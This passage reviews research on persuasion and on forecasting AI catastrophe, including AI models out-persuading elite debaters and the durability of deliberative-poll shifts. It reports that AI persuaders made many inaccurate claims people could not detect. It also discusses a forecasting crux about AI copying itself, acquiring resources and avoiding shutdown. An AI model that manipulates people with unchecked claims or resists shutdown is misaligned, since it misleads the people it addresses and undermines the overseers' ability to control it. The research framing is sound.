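These results are reassuring for organisers who use trained moderators, balanced briefing materials and private final surveys, as deliberative polls do, but a reading group run by a volunteer may have none of these. The analysis also concerns social advantage, not charm or a reputation for expertise. In the risk-ranking workshops, where groups had to agree on a single list, members' rankings moved much closer together, so the discussion format probably matters a good deal.

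### Persuaders without a stage

If an AI system that argues by text persuades people as well as a gifted speaker does, then a face, a voice and stage presence can't be essential to persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared such systems with unusually persuasive people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

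The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the expert groups. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. Forty-three returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations.

| Persuader | Words per message | Shift compared with control (points) |
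|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 55 | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | 13 to 14 |

The AI easily beat the debaters until Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to the length and speed of theirs. It then only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also lowered people's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much. This suggests that the AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could tell people in 14 minutes.

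Individual human persuaders differed very little within each group, with a typical spread of about 0.7 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual people was higher than the AI average. Persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. So in a text conversation between strangers, it hardly seems to matter which human debater a person meets.

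### Many claims, true or false

The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without limits and about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with only 75% for the number of accurate claims. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

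People responded to the quantity of information, which doesn't show that they responded to its quality. They may have treated a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without judging each one. Dr Fox's audience also had no way to check what they heard. A lecturer who lists twenty ways AI could end civilisation might persuade a class more than one who examines two carefully, even if the second teaches the class more.

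The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The limited AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims were apparently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or answered what the other person had just written.

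Earlier research found similar results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews large experiments in which the amount of factual information in an AI's answers mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored its message to the individual, although another study found that tailoring messages to a person's psychology helped. Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither tailoring nor conversation added much to the effect of a single generic message. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chat of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, far more than a typical advert.

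In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven AI models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. So the identity of the persuader can matter even in plain text, though this comparison alone doesn't show whether the more persuasive models had better arguments or presented them better.

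Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Charisma, as with the envelope-stuffers, and facts about a charity can both change what people do, so a speaker doesn't have to be inspiring to get people to act.

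All these conversations took place in writing, so they lacked most of what makes a lecturer good. A voice or a face could make the same information more persuasive, though Hackenburg and colleagues point to large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which attentive, non-judgemental listening added nothing to a video conversation. But they also warn that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. That caveat applies to a professor whom students have seen every week for a term.

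### Does it matter who people think is speaking?

Researchers can isolate the effect of a speaker's reputation by putting different names on the same text. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages changed their views by almost ten points. Whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author made no difference, even though most people believed the label.

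Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports, by contrast, that people were more open to an opposing argument, and more willing to share it, when they thought it came from an AI. Both findings can be right, because people can listen more willingly without being any more persuaded. The Stanford finding suggests that sceptics of AI risk might give a warning a fairer hearing if it did not come from someone they see as on the other side, though an AI would be an odd choice of neutral messenger when the subject is AI itself.

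Knowing what a speaker wants may matter more than knowing who the speaker is. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which about half of the participants, chosen at random, read a warning before talking to an AI that was trying to change their minds. The warning gave them some protection. Anders did the opposite when he hid his own opinion from his students. A teacher could test how much knowing her opinion matters by telling a random half of the class, before the first session, which danger she considers the worst.

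The design of *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories, would also suit research on arguments about catastrophic risk. The researchers changed one feature at a time. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation to others as a debate, and gave others a single message from the AI instead of a conversation. A control group discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. For AI risk, researchers could add a live lecturer reading the same facts, and reverse the order of the warning about AI and the objections to it for half of each group.

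## Do the shifts last, and do they bring people closer to the truth?

In a 2024 study by the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people told an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the AI argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and essentially all of that drop remained two months later.

A weekend of political discussion seems to have a much smaller lasting effect. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed up America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 523 registered voters to a Dallas hotel in September 2019. The voters discussed five subjects and rated policies from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the ratings of the 26 most partisan proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months later, 491 of the participants rated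 the policies again.

| Subject | Shift over the weekend | Shift after ten months | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −1.17 | −0.34 | 29% |
| Foreign policy | −1.00 | −0.16 | 16% |
| Economy | +0.53 | +0.07 | 13% |
| Health care | −0.23 | −0.22 | 96% |
| Environment | −0.13 | +0.07 | None |
| All 26 proposals | −0.27 | −0.09 | 33% |

About a third of the overall shift lasted, and even that probably overstates the weekend's effect. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without going to Dallas. After Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for how that group had changed over the same period, the weekend appeared to have no lasting effect on policy views. The seemingly permanent shift on health care in the table may have come more from the pandemic and the election campaign than from the discussions.

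A shift can fade even if it was justified. Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll succeeds if it shows what people think while the arguments are fresh, since people later forget them and go back to their usual friends and news sources. A student who forgets why an expert found engineered pandemics alarming may return to her old ranking without having found any flaw in the argument. An organisation that hoped she would spend her career on pandemics would still have gained very little.

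The weekend's effect on behaviour seems to have lasted longer. A year later, the participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. They had included slightly more Democrats and fewer Republicans from the start, but that would explain only about 8 of the 24 extra points. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more politically engaged. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. They also knew more about general politics after ten months, though not right after the event. A course on catastrophic risks might likewise leave students' rankings much as they were but make them more likely to read about the subject for years, an effect that would not show up in a survey of their beliefs at the end of term.

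Shifts in views on election rules appear to have lasted better. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform surveyed more than 500 people again three months after an online event. Support for letting people with felony convictions vote after prison had risen from 50% to 65% and then fell to 58%, so about half of the rise remained. Support for auditing a random sample of ballots rose from 57% to 64% and stayed there. But the organisers listed only policy changes that were still statistically significant after three months, which makes shifts look more durable than they usually are.

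Whether a shift lasts may depend mostly on what people hear afterwards. The Dallas participants went home to a bitter election campaign that attacked their new conclusions, while someone who has dropped a conspiracy theory may hear little that revives it. Views on AI are probably more like political views in this respect, because the news about AI changes every month.

### Who went back to ask about catastrophic risks?

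Follow-ups are rare in research on risk rankings. Gates emailed AI researchers five to six months after interviewing them, but had no earlier ranking to compare with their replies. Georgiadis's participants ranked causes of extinction just after reading an article, and Lundberg and Willis's workshop groups gave their final rankings at the end of the workshop, so neither study can show whether the new rankings lasted.

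Deliberative polls have come closer to testing whether shifts last, but only for single dangers. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* describes two follow-up surveys of young people who took part in a poll in July 2024. More than 400 of them had discussed climate policy, among other subjects. The surveys did not ask them to rank climate change against AI, nuclear war and pandemics, though adding such a question would have been easy.

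Any such follow-up would also need a control group, because news can shift people's estimates and hide how much of a course's effect has faded. Suppose a course raises students' average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 20%, while a control group stays at 10%. A year later, after alarming headlines, the students are at 18% and the control group is at 14%. The gap between the groups has shrunk from ten points to four, so 40% of the course's effect remains. Without the control group, 80% would seem to remain.

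### Why nobody can mark a ranking of extinction risks

A shift can last for years and still be wrong. Researchers normally judge forecasts by waiting to see what happens, which hardly works for extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. If AI has not killed everyone by then, the superforecasters will have given a 99.62% chance to what happened and the experts 97%. The evidence in favour of the superforecasters would be

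0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

A likelihood ratio of 1.03 should barely change anyone's mind about which group was right. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the experts by about 8 to 1, but no one would be alive to use it.

Rankings are even harder to score. Most people who rank AI above nuclear war, and most who do the reverse, expect that neither will cause extinction this century. If neither does, that outcome fits both rankings equally well.

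So researchers need substitutes. One is reciprocal scoring, in which the tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. The most natural is accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years, on the theory that people who understand the near future may also understand the far future better.

### What the forecasters got right by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These questions were about nuclear weapons, bioweapons, climate technology and AI. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

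| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts gave the Olympiad result, in a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same advances in language models lay behind all four achievements, so they clearly weren't independent. Multiplying the four ratios as if they were would make the combined results about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts, so the true figure is much lower. Even so, the four results are far stronger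 evidence about the two groups' accuracy than humanity's survival to 2100 would be.

On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

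The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Overall, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the third percentile of participants.

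Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about things that change slowly or about unlikely events, which did not happen. This gives some support to the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. But expecting slow change worked badly on the AI questions, which matter most to that dispute.

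Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a large gain. A class could get some of the same benefit by averaging its members' private estimates, even if the discussion doesn't change anyone's mind.

These results cannot show whether the discussions made the forecasts more accurate, because too few participants had answered the shorter-run questions beforehand.

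### Did the accurate forecasters worry more?

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their forecasts for 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so these results give no reason to trust low estimates of extinction more than high ones.

This weakens one argument for the superforecasters' numbers, which is that people who forecast well over short periods tend to worry less about the long run. It also means that the worried experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks are no reason to trust their risk estimates more. It is in some tension with the finding that participants with good reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of every risk.

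A correlation near zero doesn't prove that there is no connection. Luck has a large influence on a score from 38 questions, many of them related, and luck hides real correlations. Suppose that forecasting skill has a true correlation of 0.3 with low estimates of risk, and that skill accounts for only a fifth of the variation in people's scores. The expected correlation with the scores is then

0.3 × √0.2 ≈ 0.13

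Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a real but modest link could easily have gone undetected.

More questions will resolve in 2030, and some are closer to the dispute about AI. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been more accurate, but they could still be wrong about whether AGI will kill anyone.

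### How the experts have moved since

The best record of changing expert opinion comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Introducing LEAP*. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public give probabilities, and they answer some questions more than once. They are exposed to a large amount of news between answers, rather than to a course or debate.

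Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Todd (2026) notes in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had given a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem of this kind.

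Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the panel, also checked his own forecasts. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI systems scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He chose which forecasts to check, and he has long argued that AI could advance quickly, but the errors he lists are large and consistent with the tournament's results.

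Forecasters were more accurate about AI's effects. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large change in employment or economic output by now. This matters because the two sides in earlier debates disagreed more about AI's effects than about its capabilities.

The panel's opinions have changed, but not dramatically. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

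| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These figures for the experts and superforecasters come from 264 people who answered both times, so changes in who answered can't explain the rise. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than that, and 11% fell by more.

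The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and ended up close to them. Their forecasts for AGI are now close too. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters expected advanced AI by 2060 and its AI experts by 2046. In 2026, the panel's median dates were 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, assuming most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definitions and the people differ, so the superforecasters' 13-year change is only a rough guide. Still, events may have narrowed this gap more than four months of argument did.

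A larger impact from AI is not necessarily a more dangerous one. About 70% of the panel's superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public.

### Faster AI, higher risk

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow progress, with AI still a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The table also includes the experts' estimates without either assumption, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

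| Experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the panel's experts give 5%. This difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups are made up of different people. The tournament had 32 AI specialists, while the panel includes economists and policy researchers, among others. The panel's estimate could be lower even if everyone in both groups had become more worried since 2022.

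The speed of progress also affects where AI ranks. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. So a person who learns that AI is advancing faster than she thought has a reason to move it up her list, even without hearing a new argument about how it might kill people.

The experts' median estimates for 2100 are 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If the latest results lead someone who shares those estimates to move 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress, her overall estimate should rise by 0.2 × (10 − 2), or 1.6 points. That is much less than the 6.4-point rise after Soares's talk at Harvard, though the Harvard question was about a different outcome.

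The forecasts also cast some doubt on the direction in which opinions moved during the tournament. In 2022, both groups lowered their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, shortly before AI advanced faster than either group had expected. If faster progress makes disaster more likely, as the panel's experts think, participants who had foreseen it would have had a reason to raise their estimates. But participants may also have learned something reassuring that was unrelated to the speed of progress.

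The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun collecting forecasts from AI models. By July 2026, the best models had matched superforecasters on its benchmark of shorter-range questions. In September, the median forecast from four models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, both more than double the experts' figures. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. Nobody can check these forecasts against events in 2100 yet either, but models can answer the same questions every week without the fatigue that the tournament's participants often complained of.

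### Where the cruxes stand

The leading shared crux from the 2023 adversarial collaboration was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Unless a group reports this sooner, the question won't be settled until 2030.

A yes requires independent evaluators to find all the specified abilities, so an alarming incident would not be enough. Anthropic's voluntary decision in 2026 to withhold a model called Mythos does not meet this requirement, although some of the panel's forecasters took it as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous threshold, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The *Singapore Consensus*'s judgement that AI systems already used some of the abilities needed for a loss of control in certain scenarios does not meet it either.

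Either answer would leave most of the disagreement in place. By the autumn of 2026, about half of the time allowed for the question had passed. Yael, the concerned participant in the median pair, had given such a finding a 31.5% chance and an existential catastrophe a 22.9% chance. If she had spread the chance of a finding evenly over the period and none had come by the halfway point, she would now put that chance at about 19%, and her estimate of the catastrophe risk would have fallen to about 21.5%. A finding would have raised her risk estimate to 30.5%. Blake, the sceptic, would put the risk at about 0.2% in both cases, so their estimates would still differ by a factor of more than 100.

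The sceptics' most informative crux was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The panel's experts put the risk of a much broader event, the death of a tenth of humanity, at 5%. If the panel's superforecasters roughly agree with its experts, their median estimate for extinction from AI is still far below the crux's threshold.

The last estimates Rosenberg and colleagues report from the 11 sceptics date from the end of the project in 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, so the panel's superforecasters are a rough guide to how such people have responded to events since. Those on the panel have clearly raised their expectations of what AI will do. But they were forecasting AI's importance, and a sceptic could expect AI to matter as much as electricity and still put the risk of extinction at 0.1%.

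The Forecasting Research Institute expects most of the collaboration's questions to resolve in 2030, and asks how much people should then trust the more accurate side about 2100. Based on the tournament's results so far, the answer may be not much, because the best near-term forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the distant future than the other participants.
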